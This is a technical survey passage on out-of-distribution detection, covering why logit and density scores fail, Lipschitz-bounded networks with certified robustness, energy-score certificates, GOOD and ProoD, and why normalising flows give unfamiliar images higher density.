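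A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was tested on dogs, and a distance score on its features reached an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had learned what separates cats from aeroplanes and trucks, but its training did not require it to learn what separates cats from dogs. A linear classifier trained directly to separate in-distribution from OOD features gave a measure of how much OOD information the features of larger networks contain. Even with this training, and with features from a very large model pre-trained on internet-scale data, the error stayed above 5% on a difficult set of new classes. Selecting the most useful feature directions for each OOD dataset raised the AUROC of the distance score by more than 10 points on average, but directions that suited one dataset did worse on others.

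Li and colleagues tested scores based on logits on ImageNet photographs that show several objects and so have more than one correct label. These images are in-distribution but their labels are uncertain, and the scores separated them from new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks were also as confident about striped textures, which are OOD, as about ordinary images. Across 14 networks, the scores accepted an average of more than 60% of OOD inputs as in-distribution at the usual threshold.

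The argument also applies to methods that estimate the network's uncertainty about its weights. With unlimited training data, that uncertainty would disappear, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In a test with a simple Bayesian last layer, which represents uncertainty about the final weights, detection became worse as the training set grew. Adding a class for outliers helps only with outliers similar to the training examples of that class. A network trained to separate keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice.

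Density fails for a related reason. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is OOD are

[q(x) / p(x)] × (prior odds),

where p is the in-distribution density and q the OOD density. Knowing p is not enough. Li and colleagues take p as a bell curve centred at 0 and q as one centred at 2, both with variance 1. Using the exact density p as the score gives an AUROC of 0.855, because it flags inputs near −2 as readily as inputs near 2, although hardly any OOD inputs lie near −2. A false density model centred very far to the left simply rates larger values as more OOD, and it gives the best possible AUROC, 0.921. A worse model of the data can thus be a better detector.

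The scores do measure something other than the odds of being OOD, and the examples are real failures, but they give weaker support to the conclusion that the whole enterprise is flawed. Since q is unknown before deployment, no method can compute the correct odds, so the objection applies to every possible detector and is not by itself a reason to prefer one over another. A designer can instead make an assumption about q and check whether it holds well enough. For example, a density threshold is the best possible test when OOD inputs are spread uniformly in the chosen coordinates. Choosing coordinates is then a way to state the assumption, and the designer looks for features in which unfamiliar inputs really do spread out and familiar ones do not.

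The evidence also does not show that the errors are unavoidable. Li and colleagues treat a linear classifier as the limit for all feature-based methods, but it is only the best linear separation of one layer's features. A curved boundary or an earlier layer might do better. They also report that pre-training on many classes generally improves detection and that outlier exposure helped on most of their tests with new classes, although it lowered accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions by more than 10%.

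Whether label uncertainty is the wrong thing to measure depends on the detector's purpose. If the detector is used to decide whether to trust a prediction, it is reasonable to send a person an ambiguous photograph with two correct labels, even though the photograph is in-distribution. The objection is strongest where a confident answer about a new kind of object would be dangerous, because the logits may not indicate that the object is new.

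## Mathematical results on networks with limited sensitivity, and per-input guarantees

A detector can be right about an input and wrong about a nearly identical copy. A known Lipschitz constant can rule this out for individual inputs, because it limits how much the network's outputs can change when the input changes by a given amount. The same limit restricts how sharply a detector can separate similar inputs, so building robustness into the network can both help and hinder OOD detection.

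### How a network gets a known constant

A network applies its layers in sequence, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. If one layer at most doubles distances and the next at most triples them, together they increase distances at most sixfold. For a linear layer Wx + b and Euclidean distances, the constant is the largest singular value of W, which is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. ReLU has constant 1, because max(0, t) never increases the difference between two numbers.

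The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is only an upper bound on the network's constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has constant 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together leave every input unchanged and have constant 1. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) notes that computing the exact constant of an ordinary network is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, and that the product is often too large for useful guarantees. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) compared two small classifiers that each reached about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The upper bound was 7,619 after ordinary training and 15.2 when the training method limited the weights. The network with the smaller upper bound also kept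 more of its accuracy under attack.

A designer can give the whole network a constant of 1 by giving every layer a constant of 1. The simplest way is to divide each weight matrix by its largest singular value, but this can shrink some directions too much. For example, if a matrix multiplies one direction by 3 and another by 0.3, the division reduces these factors to 1 and 0.1, and ten such layers in a row would shrink the second direction by a factor of ten billion. Most certified networks therefore use orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I. All their singular values equal 1, so they preserve every length, and the product of the layers' constants is a much tighter bound on the network's constant.

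Brau and colleagues describe several ways to keep a weight matrix W orthogonal during training. A penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix pulls W towards orthogonality but does not enforce it exactly. Another method computes W from an unconstrained square matrix θ using a formula that always gives an orthogonal result, such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, so training can adjust θ freely. A third method changes the training algorithm so that each step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

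*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that if a joint network's class logits have Lipschitz constant L_c and its numerical outputs have Lipschitz constant L_r, the combined output vector has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(L_c² + L_r²). If both constants are 1, this bound is about 1.41. A guarantee for the class alone can still use L_c, and a guarantee for the number alone can use L_r. Object detectors such as LipSSD apply Lipschitz limits to networks that output classes and boxes.

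### Guarantees for a class and for a number

The margin of a classifier is the difference between its largest logit and the next largest. For perturbations measured in the Euclidean norm, the predicted class cannot change within the distance

r(x) = (f_y(x) − max_{j≠y} f_j(x)) / (√2 L),

where y is the predicted class and L is the constant of the whole logit vector. The factor √2 appears because a perturbation can lower the top logit and raise its rival at the same time. If the logit vector moves by a distance d, the gap between two of its coordinates shrinks by at most √2 d. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 in a network with constant 1 therefore give a certificate of 3/√2 = 2.12. In the general theorem that Brau and colleagues present, the factor depends on the norm. When both inputs and logits use the maximum norm, it is 2.

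A large margin guarantees little robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is small. Brau and colleagues plotted the margins of two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a margin of only 0.34, which gave it a certified radius of about 0.24.

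For a regression network with constant L, the matching bound is

|μ(x + δ) − μ(x)| ≤ L ‖δ‖.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead in metres and has Lipschitz constant 2. A perturbation of length 0.5 can then change the estimate by at most 1 metre. This bound doesn't depend on a margin, because regression has no decision boundary. If the network also predicts a variance, the same kind of bound applies to that output.

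Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant restricts regression more than classification. Béthune and colleagues point out that dividing all the logits of a classifier by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with constant 1 that predicts the same classes. They also trained a network with constant 1 to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which shows that the limit does not prevent complicated class boundaries. In regression, the same division changes the predictions. If the true distance to the car differs by 10 metres between two inputs that are 1 apart, the estimates of a network with constant 2 can differ by at most 2 metres, so at least one of them must be wrong by at least 4 metres.

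Dividing the logits does not improve the certificates either, since it shrinks the margin by the same factor as the constant L. Training has to produce large margins while keeping L fixed. Brau and colleagues describe loss functions that do this, such as one that penalizes any training example whose margin is below √2 L ε, where ε is the radius the designer wants to certify.

### A certificate for the energy score

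The energy score has the same kind of guarantee. Its derivative with respect to logit k is −p_k, the negative of the probability of class k. The probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1, so the gradient has length at most 1. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) uses this argument to prove that the energy is 1-Lipschitz in the logits, meaning it changes by no more than the distance the logit vector moves. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) gives a stronger bound, that the energy changes by no more than the largest change in any single logit.

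A network whose logits have constant L therefore satisfies

|E(x + δ) − E(x)| ≤ L ‖δ‖.

With a threshold τ, no perturbation shorter than |E(x) − τ| / L can change the detector's decision on x, so robustness up to that length is proven for each input. Suppose L = 1 and τ = −5. The detector accepts an input with energy −7, and an attacker would have to raise the energy by 2 to have it flagged, which requires a perturbation of length at least 2. The detector flags an input with energy −3, and continues to flag it under every perturbation shorter than 2.

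The certificates for the class and the verdict can differ widely. If two logits are both 6.31 and the rest are far lower, the energy is about −7.0 and the verdict holds within a distance of 2, but the margin is zero, so the class has no certificate. This could happen with a digit that looks like both a 4 and a 9. The detector would reliably accept the image as a digit, but a tiny perturbation might change which digit the network reports.

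Networks with constant 1 often have small differences between logits, as the margin of 0.34 above suggests, and the ordinary energy then depends mostly on the number of classes. A temperature T helps:

E_T(x) = −T log Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T).

For logits 0.4, 0.1 and 0, the energy is −1.28 at T = 1 and −0.41 at T = 0.1. The second value is close to −0.4, the negative of the largest logit. The energy's Lipschitz constant with respect to the logits is 1 at every temperature, because its derivatives are always the negatives of probabilities.

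A regression network has no energy score, but a distance score can provide a similar certificate. Let the features h(x) have Lipschitz constant L, and let the score be the distance from h(x) to the nearest training features. By the triangle inequality, the score changes by no more than the distance the features move, so it also has Lipschitz constant L. The gap between the score and the threshold, divided by L, is again a certificate. Because the score does not use the output layer, the same design works for both classification and regression.

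In an object detector, the energy certificate covers only a fixed location in the image. If a perturbation changes which box the detector proposes, the energy is computed for a different part of the image and the certificate no longer applies.

### How the same limit can hinder detection

The bound applies to every nearby input, including those that are out-of-distribution (OOD). With L = 1, an OOD input at distance 0.5 from an accepted input can differ from it in energy by at most 0.5. If the accepted input has energy −7 and the threshold is −5, the OOD input has energy at most −6.5, so the detector must accept it. More training cannot change this as long as the accepted input's energy and the threshold stay the same.

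A lower threshold could separate the two inputs, but their certificates would be small. For an accepted input x and a flagged input x′, the two certified distances add up to (E(x′) − E(x))/L, which is at most ‖x − x′‖. If the inputs are 0.5 apart, their certificates sum to at most 0.5. A detector cannot guarantee a radius of 2 around familiar inputs and also flag unfamiliar inputs within that radius.

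How often this matters depends on the data. Two colour images of 32 by 32 pixels whose values all differ by 0.25 are 13.9 apart, so a network can satisfy the bound and still give unrelated photographs very different outputs. A small scratch on a product is harder to separate, because if it changes 20 values by 0.1 each, the scratched and intact images are only 0.45 apart. A network with constant 1 can still flag the scratch, but its certificates for both images will be small.

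An upper bound on sensitivity also does not ensure that unfamiliar inputs get different scores from familiar ones. A function that returns −7 for every input has Lipschitz constant 0, so it satisfies every upper bound and gives each input an unlimited certificate, but its AUROC is 0.5. The blind spots of the last layer are a less extreme example, since a layer can have Lipschitz constant 1 and still discard some directions entirely.

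Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant to 1 slows the rise in confidence away from the data, because the gap between two logits can then grow by at most √2 per unit of distance in the input. Confidence can still become high far from the data, because the theorem by Hein and colleagues also covers ReLU networks with this limit.

### Feature collapse and the lower bound

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps very different inputs to nearly the same features. No score that uses only these features can then tell the inputs apart. To prevent collapse, the network needs a lower bound as well as an upper one:

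ℓ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖, with ℓ > 0.

If ℓ = 0.5, two inputs that are 10 apart must have features at least 5 apart.

If an input is at distance D from the nearest training input, the two bounds together imply that its distance score, the distance from its features to the nearest training features, lies between ℓD and LD. If ℓ = 0.5, L = 1 and the detector flags scores above 2, it must accept every input with D below 2 and flag every input with D above 4. For D between 2 and 4, the result depends on what the network has learned.

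A residual layer, which adds a learned change g(x) to its input x, can provide both bounds. If g has a Lipschitz constant c below 1, the triangle inequality shows that the layer multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. SNGP, a detector that uses distances to the training data, relies on such layers. The guarantee weakens with depth because the bounds multiply across layers. At c = 0.5, the factor is between 0.5 and 1.5 for one layer, and between about 0.001 and 58 for ten.

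The lower bound also limits the architecture. Luo and colleagues show that a linear layer with fewer outputs than inputs must map some different inputs to the same output, even if its rows are orthogonal and its Lipschitz constant is 1. So must any continuous function from all points of a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one. A network that reduces 3,072 pixel values to 128 features therefore cannot satisfy the lower bound for all inputs. It might satisfy the bound on a smaller set, such as realistic photographs, but nobody can prove this from the weights without a mathematical description of that set.

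Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image, are more restricted. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove in *LipNeXt* that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero value, which must be 1 or −1. This assumes the filter moves one pixel at a time and wraps around at the edges of the image. Such a filter can only shift the image and, if the value is −1, reverse its sign, so it cannot blur the image or detect edges.

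The most serious drawback is that the lower bound forces the features to preserve many differences that a useful classifier ignores, such as the lighting or the position of a car in the picture. In the extreme case ℓ = L = 1, the distance between features equals the distance between inputs, so the score is the pixel distance to the nearest training image, and training the network contributes nothing to the detector. Looser bounds let the network learn more useful distances, but they leave a wider range of inputs without a guaranteed verdict.

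Certified classifiers usually satisfy only the upper bound. One of the activation functions in *LipNeXt* takes the absolute value of some coordinates. This preserves the length of a vector but maps 1 and −1 to the same number. The network also pools each channel into a single value. Neither step weakens the certificate for the class, but both can remove differences that an OOD detector needs.

### Learning the distance to the edge of the data

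A network can learn one distance to use for detection instead of preserving all distances. The signed distance function of a set gives the distance to the set's boundary, positive inside the set and negative outside. If the training data fill the interval from 0 to 1, the signed distance is 0.5 at the input 0.5 and −0.3 at the input 1.3. The detection score is the negative of this function, so higher scores mean an input is further out-of-distribution.

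The function has Lipschitz constant 1, and its slope is exactly 1 almost everywhere, which rules out a constant function. The certificate is also as large as possible, because moving an input straight towards the boundary changes the score by exactly the distance moved.

Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, trained a network to approximate this function without class labels or real outliers. The network has orthogonal layers and constant 1, and it learns to separate training inputs (y = 1) from artificial ones (y = −1). The loss for one example is

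λ max(0, m − y f(x)) − y f(x).

The first term penalizes inputs on the wrong side of the margin m. The second pushes the scores of the two groups as far apart as the Lipschitz limit allows. If the artificial inputs fill the space around the data except for a gap of width 2m, the best possible f equals the signed distance plus m on both groups.

Random images rarely lie near the boundary of the data, so the training procedure starts from random points and uses the network's gradient to move them towards the current boundary. It then trains the network against the new points and repeats the two steps.

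The constant also gives a certified AUROC, which is the share of pairs of one in-distribution and one OOD input that are guaranteed to stay correctly ordered under an attack of size ε. Such an attack can lower the in-distribution score by at most ε and raise the OOD score by at most ε, so a correctly ordered pair counts if its scores differ by more than 2ε. Béthune and colleagues trained a separate detector for each class of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and treated the other nine classes as OOD. The table gives the averages.

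| Euclidean attack size | Certified AUROC, MNIST | Certified AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 0.955 | 0.574 |
| 0.031 | 0.932 | 0.531 |
| 0.063 | 0.899 | 0.488 |
| 0.141 | 0.784 | 0.384 |
| 0.282 | 0.575 | 0.225 |

On unattacked MNIST inputs, the detector performed about as well as Deep SVDD, a standard method without certificates, which reached an AUROC of 0.948. On CIFAR-10 it did worse than Deep SVDD (0.574 against 0.648), so a certificate could guarantee only weak detection. On larger photographs, where the network learned cats and had to flag dogs, its AUROC barely exceeded 0.55. The paper attributes this to the Euclidean distance between pixels, which is a poor measure of whether photographs have similar content.

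The certified attacks are also small. An attack of size 0.141, spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, changes each pixel by 0.005, or about one of 255 grey levels. The certified AUROC varied widely between digits. At size 0.282, it was 0.962 for the digit 1 but 0.141 for the digit 2.

The method suits low-dimensional measurements better. On 19 tables of numerical data, with anomalies mixed into the training data, its average rank among 15 methods was 7.1, compared with 4.5 for the best. Because it needs no labels, it can check inputs for either a classifier or a regression network, but it is a second network in addition to the predictor.

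### Bounding the confidence around OOD inputs

Another approach builds the guarantee into outlier exposure. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduced GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection). During training, GOOD computes an upper bound on the network's confidence for all inputs within a maximum-norm distance ε of each outlier and lowers that bound.

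The bound comes from interval bound propagation, which replaces the value of each input coordinate and unit with an interval. Suppose a hidden unit computes 2x_1 − 3x_2, which is 0.4 at the input (0.5, 0.2). If each coordinate can change by up to 0.1, the largest possible value is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9 and the smallest is 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1. ReLU turns this interval into one from 0 to 0.9, which the next layer takes as input. At the last layer, intervals for the differences between logits give an upper bound on the softmax confidence.

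The intervals are always valid but can be much too wide, because the method treats units as if they varied independently. For example, if two units both equal x_1, their difference is always zero. But if x_1 can move by 0.1 in either direction, the method only bounds the difference between −0.2 and 0.2. This extra width accumulates over the layers, so GOOD uses fairly shallow networks and relies on training to keep the intervals narrow.

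Some auxiliary outliers resemble the training classes so closely that training the network to give them low confidence also lowers its confidence on familiar images. The GOOD80 variant applies the worst-case loss only to the 80% of outliers with the lowest bounds and an ordinary loss to the rest, while GOOD100 applies the worst-case loss to all of them.

The guaranteed AUROC is computed with every OOD input at its upper bound on confidence and in-distribution inputs unattacked. The true worst-case AUROC lies between this value and the AUROC under the strongest attack found. In the table, the attack size is 0.03 for networks trained on SVHN and 0.01 for those trained on CIFAR-10.

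| Method | Training data / OOD data | Accuracy | AUROC, unattacked | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 1.000 | 0.625 | 0 |
| GOOD100 | SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| Outlier exposure | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 90.7% | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| GOOD80 | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
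| GOOD100 | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

When house numbers are the training data and photographs of objects are OOD, the guarantee barely lowers the AUROC on unattacked inputs. In the near-OOD case, the stronger guarantee of GOOD100 lowers the unattacked AUROC from 0.924 to 0.700. On MNIST with handwritten letters as OOD inputs, GOOD100 reached an AUROC of 0.990 on unattacked letters, but the guaranteed AUROC for attacks of size 0.3 was only 0.033. Attacks of that size can change much of a letter's shape.

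### Separating the guarantee from the classifier

GOOD has to certify the whole classifier, which restricts its size. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, removed this restriction with a design called ProoD. A small certified network estimates the probability p(i|x) that the input is in-distribution, and an ordinary classifier of any size estimates the class probabilities p(y|x, i). ProoD combines them:

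p(y|x) = p(y|x, i) p(i|x) + (1/K)(1 − p(i|x)).

As the small network's probability p(i|x) that the input is in-distribution approaches 0, the combined probabilities approach 1/K for every class. The classifier's probability cannot exceed 1, so the combined confidence is at most 1/K + (1 − 1/K) p(i|x). With ten classes, if p(i|x) is certified to be at most 0.2 throughout the region around an input, the confidence cannot exceed 0.28 anywhere in that region, even if an attacker completely fools the classifier.

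ProoD also changes the behaviour far from the data. The last layer of the small network has only negative weights, and the hidden units that feed it are never negative, so the network's output has a fixed maximum. Along a ray on which at least one of those units keeps growing, the output falls without limit. As a result, p(i|x) tends to 0 and every class probability tends to 1/K, the opposite of what happens in an ordinary ReLU network.

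Meinke and colleagues tested ProoD on Restricted ImageNet, which contains photographs of nine types of animals. The attacks had a maximum norm of 0.01. ProoD classified 97.3% of the animals correctly, compared with 97.1% for outlier exposure.

| OOD images | Outlier exposure, unattacked | Outlier exposure, attacked | ProoD, unattacked | ProoD, attacked | ProoD, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
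| Flowers | 0.969 | 0.002 | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| Aircraft | 0.997 | 0.004 | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.674 |
| Cars | 0.999 | 0.018 | 0.999 | 0.662 | 0.657 |
| Smooth noise | 0.980 | 0.019 | 0.986 | 0.535 | 0.527 |

ProoD matched outlier exposure on unattacked images, but the attacks reduced outlier exposure's results to almost zero. ProoD's attacked and guaranteed values are so close that a better attack could hardly lower its results. The guarantee is modest, since a value of 0.575 means that about 57% of pairs are certain to stay in the right order. The guaranteed value was only 0.173 on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data.

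Much of the unattacked performance comes from the ordinary classifier. On flowers, the small network alone had an AUROC of 0.815 without attacks and a guaranteed AUROC of 0.768. Combining it with the classifier raised the AUROC without attacks to 0.969 but lowered the guaranteed AUROC to 0.575. The designer can adjust part of this trade-off by adding a constant to the small network's output to reflect how rare OOD inputs are expected to be. The constant of 4 used in this test multiplies the assumed odds of an in-distribution input by about 55.

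A method can guarantee an AUROC above zero but give no useful guarantee at the threshold a system uses. Meinke and colleagues found that no existing method, including ProoD, could give a non-trivial bound on the FPR under attack when the threshold accepted 95% of in-distribution inputs. GOOD and ProoD also leave in-distribution inputs unprotected, so an attacker may make the system reject a photograph of a familiar animal.

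The formula could be adapted to regression by mixing the predicted bell curve with a much wider default curve. The probability of any range of targets would then be at most p(i|x) plus that range's probability under the default curve. Meinke and colleagues tested only classifiers, so how well this would work in practice is unknown.

### Certified networks in 2026

Certified classifiers have grown since these detectors appeared. In *LipNeXt*, Hu and colleagues trained networks with Lipschitz constant 1 and up to two billion weights. These networks mix information between positions by shifting parts of the image, which preserves distances and avoids the computation that orthogonal convolutions require. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius.

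| Training data | Euclidean radius | Accuracy, unattacked | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.424 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.424 | 63.6% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet | 0.141 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The training data for the CIFAR networks also included images from a generative model. The two ImageNet rows come from separate networks, because training for a larger radius lowers accuracy. An earlier network with 51 million weights had a certified accuracy of 14.2% at radius 1 on ImageNet, so larger networks have helped. However, on a 224 by 224 pixel image, an evenly spread perturbation of length 1 changes each value by less than one level out of 255.

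These certificates cover the predicted class but not the OOD decision. The energy certificate also applies to such a network, since its logits have a known Lipschitz constant, but high certified accuracy does not imply that familiar and unfamiliar inputs have widely separated energies.

Attention layers are the main obstacle to certifying transformers, the architecture behind most large language models and many image models. An attention layer replaces each element of a sequence with a weighted average, and the weights depend on products of the elements. For example, the sequence could be three numbers, 0, s and −s, with the weights for the first position given by the softmax of the products of the first number with each of the three. These products are all zero, so the weights are equal and the output at that position is 0. If the first number changes slightly, this output changes 1/3 +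 2s²/3 times as much. This factor is 67 for s = 10 and about 6,667 for s = 100, and it grows without limit as s increases, so no single constant bounds the layer's sensitivity for all inputs.

Researchers have modified attention so that its sensitivity has a finite bound, but the modified networks either lose accuracy or have enormous bounds. Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with 145 million weights to predict the next token in a text. With a bound of 10, accuracy was 21.2%, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary transformer. Matching that accuracy raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to be a useful certificate. That network's true sensitivity was probably much lower, since its largest internal value on a test batch was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional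 networks.

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by treating the network as a black box. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote over the network's outputs. Brau and colleagues give a formula for two classes which, applied to a detector's decision, certifies a Euclidean radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the winning share of the vote and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. The method works for transformers and for the detector of a regression network. But each decision requires many passes through the network, the guarantee holds only with high probability, and the detector has to work on noisy inputs.

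A theorem's guarantee holds in practice only if the software implements it correctly. The usual way to estimate a matrix's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes the Lipschitz constant too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a test of one published certifier in which a network appeared certified on 98.42% of MNIST images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share. Low-precision arithmetic creates a similar risk, because rounding can leave the weights not exactly orthogonal.

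## Experiments with networks that estimate the density of their inputs

A regression network has no energy score, but the density of the inputs does not involve the target, so a design for both classification and regression can use it instead. Three designs build a density estimate into the predictor. Researchers have tested each design on both tasks, but always trained a separate network for each task.

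### An invertible network with a linear predictor

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features*, put a linear predictor on top of a normalising flow. A flow is a network in which every step can be undone, so it turns an input x into a feature vector z = f(x) of the same length without losing information. The linear predictor uses z to compute logits when predicting a class, or a mean and a variance when predicting a number.

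The flow also provides a density. The designer assumes that z follows a standard bell curve in every coordinate, and the change-of-variables formula converts the density of z into the density of x:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The determinant measures how much f stretches volume around x. If f triples the volume of a small region, the density at x is three times the density at z.

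For most networks, computing the determinant takes a lot of work, so flows use coupling layers. A coupling layer splits its input into two halves, x_a and x_b. It leaves x_a unchanged and replaces x_b with (x_b + t(x_a)) exp(s(x_a)), where ordinary neural networks compute t and s. The layer can be inverted because x_a is still available to recompute t and s. The log of the determinant is the sum of the values of s. If x = (1, 2), t = −1.5 and s = log 3, then z = (1, 1.5), the log density of z is −3.46, and adding log 3 gives log p(x) = −2.36.

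Training maximises

log p(y|x) + λ log p(x),

summed over the training examples. The weight λ is needed because a small colour image has D = 3,072 values but only one label, so at λ = 1 the density would dominate. Setting λ = 1/D counts the density as an average per value. The weight also affects robustness. The determinant term rewards the flow for stretching distances, which is the opposite of limiting its Lipschitz constant, and Nalisnick and colleagues interpret a small λ as a penalty on this sensitivity.

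The network rejects an input x if its estimated density p(x) is below a threshold τ, which is the lowest density of any training example minus an optional margin. For a rejected input, it outputs the overall frequencies of the targets instead of a prediction. Both steps are the same whether the target is a class or a number.

### Tests of the hybrid model

The first regression test used 250 points from a noisy cubic curve. One hybrid network matched both the predictions of a Gaussian process, a standard method that models uncertainty, and the density curve of a separate estimator. The network's density estimate fell smoothly outside the range of the data, so the rejection rule would work there.

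In the second test, the hybrid model predicted flight delays from eight attributes. It was trained on 5 million flights and tested on the next 100,000. Its typical error was slightly larger than the best earlier result (40.46 against 38.38), but its negative log-likelihood, which also penalizes a wrong variance, was much lower (5.07 against 6.91). Later flights had somewhat lower densities than the training flights, which is consistent with a gradual change in conditions. This is evidence that the density responds to a shift in a regression task, but it does not show how well a density threshold would separate individual shifted flights from ones like the training data.

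For classification, the table gives density in bits per dimension (−log₂ p(x) divided by D), so a lower value means a higher density. NotMNIST contains images of printed letters. The last column gives the average entropy of the predicted class probabilities, which is about 2.30 when ten classes are equally likely.

| Training data / OOD data | λ | Test error | Bits per dimension, in-distribution | Bits per dimension, OOD | Entropy on OOD |
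|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST / NotMNIST | 0 | 0.67% | 81.80 | 87.74 | 0.130 |
| MNIST / NotMNIST | 0.01/D | 0.73% | 1.83 | 5.84 | 2.300 |
| MNIST / NotMNIST | 10/D | 4.01% | 1.25 | 6.17 | 2.300 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0 | 4.26% | 15.40 | 15.20 | 0.998 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.1/D | 4.86% | 3.35 | 7.06 | 1.153 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 10/D | 7.27% | 2.23 | 7.03 | 2.143 |

On MNIST, the entropy of 2.300 implies that a very small weight was enough to make the network reject nearly all the letters, and the test error rose by only 0.06 percentage points. On house numbers, the average densities were also far apart, but at the smaller weight the entropy on CIFAR-10 was only 1.153, so the network apparently still accepted many of these images. The threshold may be part of the reason, since a single very unusual training image can set it too low. Raising the weight increased the entropy to 2.143 but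 also increased the classification error from 4.86% to 7.27%.

### Higher density for unfamiliar images

The last test used house numbers for training and CIFAR-10 as OOD data. Density fails badly as a detector when the two are swapped. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers 2.389, where fewer bits mean higher density. Over 3,072 dimensions, this difference makes the density of a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. A flow trained on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST likewise assigned higher density to handwritten digits (1.833 bits per dimension, against 2.958 for clothing).

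The effect also appeared in two other kinds of density model, and averaging five flows did not remove it. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites an AUROC of 0.064 for Glow trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as OOD data. This means the score incorrectly ordered about 94% of pairs made up of one CIFAR-10 image and one house-number image. The 2019 hybrid paper acknowledges that its rejection rule can fail for this reason.

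Part of the explanation is that an input can have a high density without being typical. For example, if 3,072 independent coordinates each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the density is highest where every coordinate is 0. A random draw almost never lands near that point, because most of its coordinates lie some way from 0. OOD inputs with the same mean but a variance of 0.25 would have a higher average log density than in-distribution inputs, by (1 − 0.25)/2 = 0.375 per coordinate, or 1,152 in total, even if the density model were perfect.

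Real images show the same pattern. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but a smaller variance in all three colour channels. Nalisnick and colleagues used an approximation to show that this alone should give house numbers the higher density in flows whose determinant is the same for every input. Consistent with this, making images greyer raised their density, and images of a single constant colour had the highest density of all. A flow trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 images a low density because they vary more than house numbers.

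Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found a second cause in the coupling layers. If t(x_a) is close to −x_b, the sum x_b + t(x_a) is near zero, so s can be large, which raises the density, without pushing z far from the centre of the bell curve. A coupling layer therefore produces a high density by predicting one half of the pixels from the other half. When the halves alternate like the squares of a chessboard, the layer can do this most easily by copying neighbouring pixels, which works for any smooth image. Flows trained on images of clothing predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits very well.

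Changing the architecture helped in some cases. When Kirichenko and colleagues narrowed the networks that compute s and t, a flow trained on clothing gave digits a lower density than clothing, but a flow trained on faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher density than faces. Flows could separate two datasets when training explicitly lowered the density of one, so the failure does not come from a lack of capacity.

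Ordinary training does not favor a density that separates in-distribution inputs from OOD inputs. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density p and any finite set of OOD points, there is another density that equals p at every training example, and so has the same training loss, but is as high as one likes at the OOD points. They construct it by keeping p in tiny balls around the training examples and moving the remaining probability to the OOD points. A classifier's loss similarly leaves the energy undetermined, although the energy, unlike a density, does not have to integrate to 1.

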